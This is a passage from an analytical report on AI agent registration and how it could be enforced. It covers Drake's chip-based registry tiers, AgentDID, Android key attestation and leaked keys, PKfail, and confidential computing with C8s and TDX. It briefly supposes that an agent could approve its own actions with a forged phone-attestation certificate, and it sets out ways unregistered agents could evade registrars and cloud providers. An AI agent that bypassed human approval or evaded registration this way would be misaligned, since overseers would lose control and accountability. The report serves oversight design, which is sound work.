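To place an order, the agent has its chip sign a fresh challenge from the registrar. The registrar returns a token, which is a signed statement of the agent's identifier, tier and public key. Drake suggests that the token should last about five minutes. The agent signs its request to the supplier with the same chip. The supplier checks that the registry lists this registrar for this agent, that the registrar signed the token, and that the key named in the token signed the request. Because of the last check, a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

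This process does not check the agent itself. Measured boot would show what software the laptop loaded, but Drake leaves that to separate systems, which can attach their results to the identifier. The firm could replace the purchasing agent with a different program the next day and keep the same identity, just as an Estonian could switch programs and keep the same agent code.

### What the five tiers claim

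Drake separates two properties that people often confuse when they call something "hardware-backed": protection, which makes a key hard to copy, and scarcity, which makes keys hard to obtain in large numbers. A cloud provider's virtual TPM may protect keys well, but the provider can create as many virtual TPMs as it likes.

| Tier | Where the key sits | Protection against copying | Physical scarcity |
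|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | TPM in a physical machine | Strong | One accepted chip per identity |
| Portable | Smart card or security token | Strong | One accepted token per identity |
| Enclave | Protected area of a device's hardware | Only where the vendor's attestation confirms it | None claimed |
| Virtual | Key or TPM supplied by a cloud or virtual machine host | Depends on the operator | None claimed against the operator |
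| Declared | Ordinary software | None claimed | None claimed |

The enclave tier does not guarantee that a key is in protected hardware. Where a platform offers no way to check this remotely, the registrar may accept the user's claim and then check only that the same key is used each time. An ordinary software key would pass this test. 1id.com enrols Apple devices this way, so Drake forbids relying parties to treat the tier alone as proof that nobody can copy the key.

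Agents can move up to a stronger group of tiers but not down. An agent that moves from a software key to a TPM must give up the software key permanently. If it kept the old key as a backup, a thief could copy that key and use it to take over the better-protected identity.

### A thousand identities or a thousand copies

At the top two tiers, 1,000 identities need 1,000 accepted chips or tokens. At a hypothetical $30 each, they would cost $30,000. This would deter someone who expected to earn $1 from each fake account, but not someone who expected to steal $5,000 with each. A company that already owned 1,000 suitable laptops would pay nothing extra.

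Buying used computers would not be a cheap way to get new identities, because the first identity registered with a chip reserves it permanently, even after the agent is retired. An honest buyer of a used laptop might therefore also be unable to register an agent with its TPM. The seller has to disable or retire the old identity before handing over the machine, because whoever has the chip can sign as the agent.

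If the firm runs 1,000 copies of its purchasing agent on one server, they can all use the same chip and identity. Drake intends identity to belong to an accountable actor, not to each running program. Drake also recommends that busy agents authenticate a whole connection at once, so that one signature from the chip covers many requests. The scheme therefore limits the number of identities but not the number of running agents.

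Tying identities to chips rather than to individual agents is enough for some purposes. If an email service let each top-tier identity send 100 messages a day, sending 100,000 a day would take 1,000 chips, however many agents did the work. Drake's own email service, MailPal.com, already sets different sending limits for different tiers. But a regulator would learn little from these identities about how many agents a firm was running, and a supplier that received a bad order could not tell which copy of an agent had placed it. Shared API keys have the same weakness, although a key inside a chip is much harder to steal.

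Giving every program its own chip would be impractical in most firms. Companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one in the figures that Kurtz and Krawiecka cite, and 144 in an analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite. At the higher ratio, a firm with 500 employees would have 72,000 machine identities. Many would not be agents, but even a small fraction could outnumber its computers. The firm's agents would have to share chips or register at a lower tier.

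At the declared tier, 1,000 identities need 1,000 software keys and no hardware. Drake recommends that registrars limit the rate of enrolment and requires the registry operator to enforce its own limits, but lets them choose the numbers.

### The broader claim in May

Drake (2026) claimed in version 03 of *Agent Identity Registry System*, published in May, that "creating N identities requires N distinct physical devices". The summary listed secure enclaves and virtual TPMs among the hardware that enforced this limit, but Drake acknowledged in a later table that a virtual TPM does not constrain the company that controls it.

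Version 03 also let any organisation with an internet domain run its own section of the register. One chip could enrol in several sections and have a different identity in each. The enrolment steps accepted either of two types of endorsement key, so a chip with both could have produced two fingerprints.

Version 05 has one worldwide section and one accepted type of TPM key, and it claims scarcity only for physical TPMs and tokens. Drake now adds that what matters is that an identity costs something to get and that others can hold its user to account, and that the number of identities need not match the number of devices exactly. One reason is that a manufacturer could certify a new key for an old chip, and the register would then treat that chip as new. The figure of 1,000 chips for 1,000 identities therefore holds only if manufacturers do not do this.

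The October claim is easier to defend but covers fewer agents, because those that run on rented virtual machines would generally fall outside it.

### Why software-only agents may register

A register that required a security chip would exclude many honest agents. In version 03, Drake gave the examples of cloud functions, containers and embedded systems, which often have no security hardware of their own. Drake would admit them with a clear label and let each service decide how much to trust agents with that label. A financial service might accept only the top two tiers, while a public chat service might accept all tiers but set lower limits for the weaker ones.

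Software-only enrolment is also the easiest route. The quick-start example in *oneid-sdk*, the Python kit for 1id.com, enrols an agent at the declared tier, with a note that this "always works". Many developers will probably copy the example and stop there. If services then accepted any valid identity without checking its tier, the chips would add nothing to enforcement.

A firm that admits only its own laptops could require chips it had recorded. A public website has no record of its visitors' chips and would lose customers by requiring hardware, so it would have a strong incentive to accept the lower tiers.

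### No way to revoke an identity

The Estonian state could withdraw an agent's code, and under Warner's bill the FTC could remove a provider from its list. Under Drake's design, only the agent can end its identity, by using its own key to sign a request for permanent retirement. No registrar, registry operator or governance authority can do this on its behalf, a principle Drake calls "No Administrative Identity Kill Switch".

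Drake's first reason is that the entry is a historical record. An agent that committed fraud in March still existed in March, and deleting its entry would separate the evidence from the agent's identity. Version 03 compared the register to an office that issues birth certificates, not a police department. This is a good argument for keeping the record, but it does not show that the identity has to remain usable, since a vehicle registry can cancel a car's plates and keep the car's history.

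Drake's other reasons concern power. The holder of a domain name can lose it through suspension or expiry, and Drake does not want agents to face that risk. Version 03 added that an identity provider that also judged behaviour could become a surveillance system. The design would avoid much of the danger that Goodman sees in a politically directed FTC, because no official could remove an individual agent from the list. A court could still force the governance authority to drop a registrar, but that would affect all of the registrar's agents, and each could move to another registrar without the old one's consent.

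The drawback is that each relying party has to block bad agents itself. If the purchasing agent began placing fraudulent orders, each of its fifty suppliers would have to find out and block it separately, or subscribe to a shared blocklist. Such a list could work well at the top tiers, where a blocked agent could not re-register with the same chip and its owner would need another one. At the declared tier, the owner would need only a new software key.

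The draft became less useful for enforcement between May and October, even as its technical checks became stricter. Under version 03, a registrar could disable a lost or compromised chip, and an identity could be shut down after the governance authority's dispute process found that someone had enrolled it with fabricated evidence. Under version 05, the authorities may add a note to such an entry for relying parties to consider, but the identity continues.

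This also affects honest owners. Suppose a thief steals the laptop and the firm has not enrolled a second chip as a backup. Disabling the stolen chip takes a signature from an active key, and the only active key is on the laptop. The firm can warn its suppliers, but it cannot switch the identity off in the register. Drake refuses to restore lost identities because an attacker could falsely report a loss and take over the identity with new hardware. A power that could only disable a chip would not create that risk, but it would be a kill switch of the kind Drake rejects.

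### Limits that the draft acknowledges

According to the security section of version 05, a dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware keys by inventing fingerprints. The registry operator would notice if the same fingerprint arrived twice, but could not tell an invented fingerprint from a real one. Drake concludes that the central index "does not bound the damage from a dishonest Registrar".

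The remedies are accreditation, audits and the removal of registrars that cheat, all of which need a working governance authority. Competition may make the problem worse, because a registrar with careless checks could attract agents that want a top-tier label without the hardware. A relying party can protect itself by accepting only registrars it trusts, but if many did so, an agent might need to choose its registrar based on which shops it wanted to use.

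The scheme also depends on the chip manufacturers, since a leaked manufacturer key could lead even an honest registrar to accept false evidence. If the governance authority stopped trusting a manufacturer's evidence, the affected chips, including those of honest owners, could not support a tier until they requalified. An agent that had enrolled a second chip from a different manufacturer could switch to it.

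Malware on the laptop could still use the chip to sign, as it could with any key held in hardware. Drake leaves this problem, and any judgement of the agent's model, safety or intentions, to other security systems. The identity would give investigators a place to start, but they could not assume that the owner had approved the order.

### What exists so far

1id.com supports all five tiers and describes itself as a beta service. Its current TPM enrolment uses an older method because Drake has not yet added the version 05 procedure. A proof of concept has run the new procedure on four TPMs. TPMs differ between manufacturers, so four is too few to show that enrolment would work on most office computers.

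The reference registry can create entries and check for duplicates, but it cannot yet process a change of chip, a move to another registrar or a retirement. Drake runs all three implementations listed in the draft, the registrar and two services that accept its credentials, so the draft offers no evidence about how competing registrars or independent shops would behave. In May the registrar had just over 20 test identities.

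### Registration without a chip

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach that needs no special hardware. The person or organisation that controls an agent creates its identifier and records it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. Issuers then sign credentials that describe the agent, and the agent shows these to others along with a signature on a nonce, a value used only once.

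Registration took about 15 seconds on a test network, and Xu and colleagues estimated that it would cost $0.88 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At that price, 1,000 identities would cost $880 and require no chips. The team's security analysis covers impersonation and false reports about an agent's condition, but not one person creating many identities. A service could require a credential from an issuer that allows only one agent per customer, but the limit would then depend on that issuer's checks.

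However, AgentDID examines the agent more closely than Drake's enrolment does. Before issuing a credential, the issuer tests the tools the agent says it can use and looks for a watermark in its text to confirm which model it runs. When two agents meet, one can check that the other is working by setting it a short task, such as summarising a passage and computing its hash. They can also compare hashes of their conversation so far to make sure neither has lost track of it.

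The model is checked only when the issuer grants the credential, so an owner could change the model afterwards without the credential showing it. The prototype also keeps its keys in a file that a thief could copy. Checking another agent's identity and condition took about 13.5 seconds in tests with up to 50 pairs at once. That delay would be acceptable for a purchasing agent that places a few orders a day, but not for a service that handles thousands of requests a minute, unless the service reused earlier results.

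Both designs assume that whoever checks the evidence is honest. Drake's registrars confirm which chip an agent uses. AgentDID's issuers confirm that a valid controller created and manages the agent, for example through a trusted registry or a website whose domain the controller has proved it owns. A government that wants to know whom to contact about a bad order would find the controller's name more useful than the chip's fingerprint.

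## Device makers' leaked keys: Android attestation and PC Secure Boot

Drake's register would rely on chip manufacturers to certify only keys that are inside their chips. Android phones and Windows PCs have relied on manufacturers in a similar way for years. Many companies handle the keys, and the person who wants to defeat the check often owns the device.

### How an app checks the phone it runs on

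Suppose one of the purchasing agent's suppliers takes orders through an Android app and wants to accept them only from unaltered phones. The app has the phone's protected hardware create a key pair whose private key never leaves that hardware. The phone returns the public key with a chain of certificates. One certificate describes the key, the app that requested it and the phone's state at startup, and includes a nonce from the supplier's server.

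Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check this chain on a separate server, because an altered phone could falsify a check it ran on itself. The server confirms that the chain leads back to a Google root key and that no key in it appears on Google's revocation list. It then compares the description with what the supplier expects.

Few apps do this directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of how Android apps store keys, found that apps requested attestation for 0.98 percent of the keys they created. That was still a big increase on an earlier study, which found only five of 112,886 apps using it in January 2021.

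### What the verdicts mean

Google recommends that developers use its Play Integrity service instead. Google runs the checks and returns a signed verdict on the app and the phone. The app part shows whether this is the version that Google Play distributes. The phone part has three levels, which Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines as follows:

| Verdict | What it means on Android 13 or later | Phones that fail |
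|---|---|---|
| Basic | The check ran on a physical Android device, whose system may be altered | Those without hardware attestation |
| Device | A certified phone runs its manufacturer's certified system, and its start-up lock is on | Altered phones and uncertified systems |
| Strong | As for "device", with security updates from the past year | Also unaltered phones without recent updates |

Each developer, not Google, decides how to respond to a verdict. A developer might ask for a second login step on a phone with a weaker verdict instead of blocking it. The supplier could accept small orders at the device level and require the strong level for large ones.

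The current definitions date from May 2025, when Google began to require hardware evidence for all three levels on Android 13 or later and added the update requirement for the strong level. Google estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5 percent, and each of the others by about 0.4 percent. Most of the phones that lost the strong verdict had presumably only missed a year of updates, not been tampered with. In many cases, perhaps, the manufacturer had stopped issuing updates. The change also affected employers, since Microsoft planned to apply the stricter rule in Intune by 30 September 2025.

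A good verdict does not show who is using the app. If the purchasing agent operated the supplier's app on an ordinary phone, the phone and the app would both pass. An optional Play Integrity signal, described in Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, could help. It alerts the developer when another app on the phone could capture the screen or control the device. The signal excludes genuine accessibility tools, such as those blind people use, and it would not show whether a controlling app was on any register.

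### One leaked key, many phones

The certificate chain is only as trustworthy as the key that signs the description. On older phones, the manufacturer installed that attestation key in the factory. Google supplied these keys, and manufacturers had to install them by batch on phones with Android 8.0 or higher (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Phones in a batch share a key to protect privacy, since a unique key would let every app recognise the phone.

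Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys. A-SIT Plus, whose software checks attestations, writes in *Leaked Keyboxes* that leaks can occur when a manufacturer or supplier uses an unprotected key format, meant for testing, in phones that go on sale. Google forbids this, but fully automating the checks is impractical, so it relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and on audits. Anyone with a leaked key can make an altered phone look genuine to every service that has not yet learned of the leak.

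The leaks matter for AI agents because new proposals build on these checks. *I-HITL* (2026) describes Countersign, an app that lets a person approve an agent's action on their phone. The hardware requires a fingerprint or face scan for each approval, and the key's certificate proves this. A forged certificate could make a key stored in ordinary software appear to have the same protection, and an agent could then approve its own actions.

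Google publishes a revocation list that any service can download. Each entry covers one attestation key and gives a status, "revoked" or "suspended", and sometimes a reason. Google normally adds a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but may take longer if many phones depend on the key or if it can first give those phones new keys. Google's documentation gives no total, though A-SIT Plus says the list covers many certificates. A count of entries would also understate the effect of revocation. If 50,000 phones shared a key and 100 impostors used copies of it, one entry would shut out all 50,100.

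OpenAI had a similar problem with its Mac certificate, but it could give customers a new version of the app. The owner of an old phone often cannot get a new factory key. *Aegon* (2026) proposes that AI agents on Android phones sign receipts for the web content they use. It requires a phone with a revoked key to generate new keys and register again, which would not work on an older phone if the new keys still depended on the revoked factory key.

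When hardware evidence is unavailable, Play Integrity falls back on other signals and issues temporary verdicts. This keeps honest owners' apps working, but the verdicts rely on weaker evidence in the meantime.

### Keys that Google issues remotely

Google's long-term answer was to stop putting these secret keys into phones at the factory. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes the replacement, Remote Key Provisioning. Each phone generates its own key pair, and the manufacturer sends only the public half to Google. Once online, the phone creates attestation keys and requests certificates for them from Google. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificates that generally last up to two months.

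Google can refuse certificates to phones with known-compromised software until their owners update them. It can also revoke one phone's keys without affecting the rest of the batch. To protect privacy, each app receives a different key, and Google splits the work between servers so that it cannot trace a key back to a phone. Google still relies on manufacturers to send it only public keys from genuine phones, but factories no longer hold a shared secret that could leak. Google says leaks of attestation keys affect only the older, factory-installed kind.

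Bires expected remotely issued keys to become mandatory with Android 13. According to Google's current documentation, manufacturers could still choose whether to support them in Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 use them exclusively. Phones with factory keys keep them for the life of the phone, so a service that required remotely issued keys today would turn away many honest owners.

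### Did evasion become harder?

Google said in December 2024 that the new verdicts would be "significantly harder and more costly" to get past, as 9to5Google (2024) reported. There is some evidence for this. Community reports that A-SIT Plus cites suggest that Google often revokes a leaked key within days to a couple of weeks once people use it widely. If getting a working key costs an evader c and the key lasts T days, staying admitted for a year costs about

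c × 365 / T

With T = 10, this is more than 36 times the cost of a key that is never revoked. A-SIT Plus treats the reports as anecdotal, and they provide little evidence about a key that one careful person uses sparingly.

Cost also affects who uses leaked keys. A-SIT Plus argues that they don't suit large fraud campaigns, which would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and for which phishing is usually cheaper. The keys are more useful to people who alter their own phones and to attackers with a specific target. By the same reasoning, hardware proof would probably hinder someone running thousands of unregistered agents more than a hobbyist running one.

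Google also says that apps using Play Integrity features have 80 percent less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This is weak evidence about forged hardware proof, because companies that adopt the service may also take other precautions, and unauthorised use could include unpaid copies of an app.

### Owners of other systems

The strongest objections come from people whose phones are secure but uncertified. GrapheneOS is an alternative, security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones. Apps that require the device verdict reject even an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone, but can accept a certified phone that lacks recent updates. Google says it cannot vouch for a system that has not been through its compatibility tests.

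GrapheneOS points out that apps could avoid the problem by using key attestation directly. The certificate contains a fingerprint of the key that verifies the operating system, and an app could accept GrapheneOS's published fingerprints alongside those of certified phones. But each developer would have to decide which systems to trust and keep the list current, which Play Integrity does for them.

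Device checks also raise concerns about competition. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reports the GrapheneOS project's argument that Google and Apple are using these checks to lock people into approved hardware and software. It also reports that European companies led by the phone maker Volla are developing an open-source alternative to Play Integrity. A service that adopted this alternative would still have to decide whose approval to accept.

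The digital rights group EFF objects to attestation itself, because it can make a computer disclose its hardware and software to a website against the owner's wishes. An agent register that required Google's device verdict would raise both objections. Google's certification rules would decide which phones could run a registered agent, and a person with an uncertified phone might have to buy a certified one to comply with the law.

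### PKfail: test keys in finished computers

PCs have a separate safeguard called Secure Boot, which refuses to load start-up software without an accepted signature, whereas measured boot only keeps a record. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes the hierarchy of keys behind it. The Platform Key, usually the hardware manufacturer's, is at the top. The keys below it can change two lists, one of accepted signers and one of software that the computer must reject. Whoever has the private half of the Platform Key can ultimately decide what the computer accepts.

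In July 2024 the security firm Binarly disclosed that manufacturers had shipped computers whose Platform Key was a test key. Firmware suppliers had provided these keys for testing and expected manufacturers to replace them with their own before sale. Some keys had "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP" in their names. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products. TechSpot reports that more than 200 models relied on a key that had leaked in late 2022.

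CERT/CC's vulnerability note *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that an attacker with the private half of such a key could sign malicious start-up software and run it with the highest privileges. That software could survive a restart and possibly a reinstallation of the operating system. The label did not help because the firmware had no automatic check to reject keys marked as untrustworthy.

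Binarly then let people upload firmware for a free check. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 images checked by September, or 7.8 percent, contained an untrusted key. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload, so the figure does not measure the share of all computers affected. The equipment varied widely and included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. Pagani also found that products still on the market contained a test key from 2011, which Binarly had previously seen only in old computers.

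The manufacturers' responses varied. Supermicro had fixed the problem in its latest firmware, while Intel said that it no longer supported the products listed. Fujitsu confirmed that some of its data centre servers were affected. CERT/CC's note lists the status of nine of its 15 companies, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, as unknown. The firmware supplier Phoenix Technologies told CERT/CC that "All Independent Firmware Vendors have had this problem" at one time or another.

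The phone and PC failures both happened because test material ended up in finished products and the certifying system had no reliable way to detect it. A checker that accepts every manufacturer's devices equally can trust a report only as far as it trusts the most careless manufacturer on the list. If the office network admitted any laptop that reported Secure Boot as on, it would admit an affected laptop running an attacker's start-up software, because that laptop would still report Secure Boot as on. The network would have a better chance of detecting this if it also compared each measurement with known-good values, but CERT/CC notes that many computers' firmware lacks the means for remote measurement.

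### Replacing the certificates from 2011

Secure Boot also needed a scheduled update. The Microsoft certificates that most Windows PCs use to check start-up software date from 2011, and Notebookcheck lists their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. The certificate that expires in October is used to sign the program that starts Windows.

Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls the replacement one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem. The new certificates date from 2023. Almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had them, and most supported older machines were to receive them through monthly updates. Some needed new firmware from the manufacturer first. PCs on unsupported versions of Windows would not get them, including Windows 10 machines whose owners had not signed up for extended updates.

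The certificates' expiry caused little immediate disruption, much less than OpenAI's revocation of its Mac certificate in May. On the day the last certificate expired, *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) expected most PCs to start as usual. Five days later, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that PCs without the new certificates still started but no longer received security patches for the start-up process.

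Replacing the certificates did not go entirely smoothly. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* warned that the update might fail on some virtual machines. A chronology from Microsoft (2026) lists a guide for administrators in November 2025, a troubleshooting guide in March, and a page for people who could not update, published five days after the first certificate expired. It does not give the share of PCs that received the new certificates. In September, Tittel's *Post Patch Tuesday Secure Boot Cleanup* (2026) still advised Windows users to check their Secure Boot status after each monthly update and repair it if necessary.

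A PC that missed the replacement is a problem for anyone who checks it remotely, because it can no longer receive updates that withdraw Microsoft's trust in a piece of start-up software. The PC still works normally, so its owner has little reason to act. A registrar could refuse such machines, but that would exclude people just for owning an old computer. It could instead accept them for low-risk uses, as Google lets apps do with weaker phones.

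### Recording each device at enrolment

GrapheneOS describes pinning as a way to limit the damage from other companies' mistakes. A service records a key from a phone when they first connect, and later accepts only fresh proof from that phone. A key leaked by another manufacturer then could not be used to impersonate the phone.

An agent register could do the same by storing each device's own key in the agent's entry. Someone with a leaked attestation key could still enrol a new agent on a fake device, but could not take over an agent that was already registered. The registrar would therefore have to be most careful at enrolment. When it learned of a leak, it could re-examine only the entries that had relied on the leaked key.

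The registrar would still have to trust the manufacturer's certificate unless it had other evidence about the device, such as an employer's record of its own laptops. A national registrar that receives an application over the internet has only the certificate, so it would have to ask the owner to bring the device in or accept that some of its entries are based on forged proof.

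## Confidential computing at compute providers

A national registrar that receives an application over the internet cannot inspect the device it came from. A cloud provider owns the computers it rents out, so it could refuse to start an unregistered agent if it could tell that a customer's virtual machine contained one.

Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, point out that on an ordinary virtual machine, a provider insider with enough privileges can read a customer's data from memory, and that customers mostly rely on contracts to prevent this. Confidential computing blocks this access but can still give the provider signed evidence of what the workload is.

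### Protected virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds, and detects tampering. The customer can run an ordinary operating system and unmodified programs inside.

Large AI models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once and have their own memory. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, available on its H100 and later data centre GPUs, keeps the provider's software out of that memory and encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU. It requires a processor that supports protected virtual machines.

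Under confidential computing, the provider still creates the virtual machine and can shut it down or cut off its network connection. A provider would need these powers to enforce a register. It can therefore refuse to run an agent, although it cannot inspect one.

### From launch measurement to key release

Suppose the firm moves its purchasing agent from the office laptop to a rented machine protected by TDX. The agent needs a password for the ordering system, and the firm wants to release it only to approved software on genuine hardware. The exchange runs as follows:

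1. Before the operating system starts, the processor's TDX software hashes the virtual machine's initial contents, such as its firmware and kernel. The result is the launch measurement.
2. The virtual machine creates a key pair and receives a nonce from the verifier. It obtains a processor report containing the launch measurement, the nonce and a hash of the new public key. A separate protected program signs the report with a key that Intel's certificates vouch for.
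3. If the workload uses a GPU, the GPU signs its own report on its firmware and settings. It uses an attestation key that it derives at start-up and certifies with an identity key built into the device.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, the nonce and the certificates, and compares the measurements with known-good values. It also refuses processors whose firmware is too old.
5. The verifier has the password encrypted with the virtual machine's public key. Only that machine holds the private key that can decrypt it.

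The hash of the public key in step 2 stops someone from passing on a genuine report from an approved machine and having the password sent to a different one. The chain also depends on nobody forging the processor's report, and researchers with physical access to servers have forged such reports.

A virtual machine with unapproved software may still start under this arrangement, but it gets no password and cannot place orders.

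### A register as the list of approved measurements

To enforce registration, the verifier would take its known-good values from the register. Each entry would hold the measurement of an approved agent and the name of whoever is answerable for it. The provider would admit a workload only if

report genuine, and nonce fresh, and measurement in register, and entry not revoked

C8s shows how much of this machinery already exists. Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing, published the design in April 2026. C8s runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many computers. It was built to protect customers' data and AI models from whoever operates the computers, not for agent registration.

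Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. A virtual machine normally downloads its containers after it has started, so the launch measurement does not cover them. C8s closes this gap in several ways. When many containers share one protected machine, a program inside that machine checks each container's hash against a signed list and blocks any container whose hash is not listed, even if the provider's management software orders it to start.

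Where each group of containers has its own protected machine, the customer can include a list of permitted container hashes in the machine's measured configuration. The customer can instead include a public key, so that the machine accepts only containers signed with the matching private key. If a registrar used its own key this way, it could approve new agent releases without changing the launch measurement. With a list of hashes, the measurement would change with every release.

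C8s also gives each group of containers its own certificate. If the firm ran 1,000 copies of its purchasing agent in separate groups, a supplier that recognised these certificates could tell which copy had placed a bad order. Drake's chip-based identities would not distinguish copies that shared a chip.

The certificates last for hours, and renewal requires a new attestation. If a registrar withdrew an agent's measurement, the agent would lose its connections to the cluster's other services when its certificate expired. Services would not need to check a separate revocation list, but a dangerous agent could keep its connections for several hours unless the provider shut it down. If the verifier failed, new agents could not join, but registered agents could keep working until their certificates expired, so the failure would be less disruptive than in a system that needs a fresh check for every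 order.

The main obstacle is that in C8s the cluster's owner signs the list of approved software, so a customer could approve an unregistered agent. A provider enforcing a public register would have to require a list signed by the registrar, and refuse network access to machines whose launch measurement did not include the program that enforces that list. It would also need a fuller history than C8s keeps, because C8s currently shows outsiders only the present list and the previous one, which would not help an investigator find out what was approved six months ago.

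### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the overhead on one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without protection, changing only the GPU mode and whether TDX was used.

| Workload | Throughput lost or time added |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
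| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The two single-GPU rows come from different models, but Asad and Grunseid traced most of the gap to software. Each command sent to a protected GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, producing the next piece of text took about 185 commands, which added

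185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the commands together removes most of this delay. Standard software also made the GPU wait while it sent each result back to the processor, and the adapted version avoided the wait. Work spread over several GPUs has a further cost, because the GPUs encrypt what they send one another, and better software cannot remove this.

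A firm that switches on protection today may not get the low figures, because widely used software does not yet include the necessary changes as standard. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) reports throughput losses of 35 to 63 percent on a single H200, an older Nvidia GPU. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. The hardware, model and software all differed from those in the Blackwell tests, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in losses.

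Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, and they tested only one server. They did not measure attestation or the time a protected machine takes to start. Start time could matter more for agents. Asad and colleagues estimate that renting a separate protected machine for each group of containers adds tens of seconds to the group's start, and that each machine typically needs a few hundred megabytes of memory before doing any work. At 300 megabytes each, separate machines for 1,000 agents would need 300 gigabytes. The delay would hardly matter for a purchasing agent that runs all day, but it would for an agent that starts afresh for every customer question.

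The purchasing agent would not need a GPU, because its model runs on the vendor's servers. If the firm wanted the model protected too, the vendor would bear the GPU costs.

### What a launch measurement misses

The purchasing agent might read its instructions from a database each morning. If someone changed "choose the cheapest supplier" to "always choose this supplier", the program and its measurement would stay the same. The firm could include the instructions in the measured software, but every change of wording would then need a new register entry. As on the laptop, the attestation report would also not show a change of model on the vendor's servers.

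An agent may download or write new code after it starts, as coding agents do in normal use, but the launch measurement covers only the tools that run that code. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program inside the protected machine, because the check compares hashes and does not monitor what programs do.

People can also change a protected machine after launch. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary management tool to enter one and gain full control. They propose measuring the running application as well as the virtual machine, and releasing secrets only to the application. This added no measurable slowdown beyond that of the protected machine. The method would catch someone who replaced the purchasing agent with another program, but not someone who changed the instructions in its database.

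### Evidence about models and execution

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to what a model did. For a single answer, the signed evidence contains hashes of the question, the model, the answer and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers the model can process. For a conversation, it also covers the earlier questions and answers. This lets the model's owner prove which model gave an answer without revealing the model.

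This would help with the purchasing agent's outside model. The vendor could attach such evidence to each answer, and the firm could check the model's hash against the register. The evidence would also reveal a changed instruction, if the instruction was part of the question and the verifier had the approved wording to compare it with. It would not show whether the agent followed the model's answer when it placed the order.

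The system can also prove which data somebody used to train or adjust a model. Training programs read records in random order, so a chained hash like the one in a TPM would give a different result each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the hashes together, using arithmetic that keeps the result to a fixed size:

dataset hash = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

The product is the same in any order, but including each record's number reveals whether someone has swapped records. A registrar could use this to check that a vendor trained an agent's model on the data it declared.

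Their prototype used TDX and an H100. They report an overhead below 11 percent for common operations, on top of the protected machine's own overhead. Two dataset tasks took 60 and 74 percent longer because the system hashed each record while reading it from disk.

A load-time check confirms that a GPU program is intact, but a memory error can let an attacker redirect the program afterwards. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) records the path the program takes and compares it with a map of permitted paths. In a test, it detected a published attack that diverted a GPU program into a function it should never have called.

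WarpGuard also records which GPU program the processor launches at each point. In one example, an attacker makes a robot use the wrong approved model, which rarely reports obstacles. Hashes alone would not reveal the problem because each program is genuine. The prototype does not yet check launches automatically, so a person has to compare the record with the expected programs.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard with eight image-processing models on a small board for robots and similar devices. The lighter version slowed the models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and the full version by 15.5 to 120. WarpGuard also depends on the operating system being trustworthy, and an evader would control the operating system on a rented machine. It would probably fail to detect hidden text that manipulates an agent, because the model runs much the same GPU code whatever text it is given.

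### Hiding work from the provider while proving registration

C8s treats the cloud provider, and even the customer's own administrators, as untrusted. Registration requires the provider to find out what its customers run. These aims conflict if the provider has to read the workload, but attestation can reveal much less than the workload itself.

An attestation report contains hashes, not the customer's data, so a provider could match the purchasing agent's hash to a register entry without seeing the firm's prices or orders. The firm could reveal even less by sending its report to the registrar's verifier and giving the provider a signed result that confirms only that the workload is registered. The provider would then not need to know which agent it was running.

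This reconciles privacy with registration only if the customer must disclose the evidence. Otherwise, someone running an unregistered agent would decline to disclose it, or say that the machine held a database. The provider could not check, because the hardware would hide the machine's contents.

A rule that required evidence from every protected machine would close this loophole, but the provider would have to reject every unapproved measurement, because a hash does not show whether software is an agent. Databases and websites would then need approval too, as would each new version a developer wanted to try. A general-purpose operating system could also load an agent after launch, so the approved list would have to exclude systems that let customers install their own software. A firm can block unapproved software on office laptops because it knows what its staff need, but a public cloud's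 customers run far more varied software.

Network traffic is a weaker clue. Even when connections are encrypted, a provider may see which services a machine contacts and how often. Regular contact with an AI company's servers might suggest an agent, but a translation tool could produce the same pattern, and C8s supports relays that hide who is contacting whom. A provider could reasonably ask the customer about such traffic, but couldn't treat it as proof of an agent.

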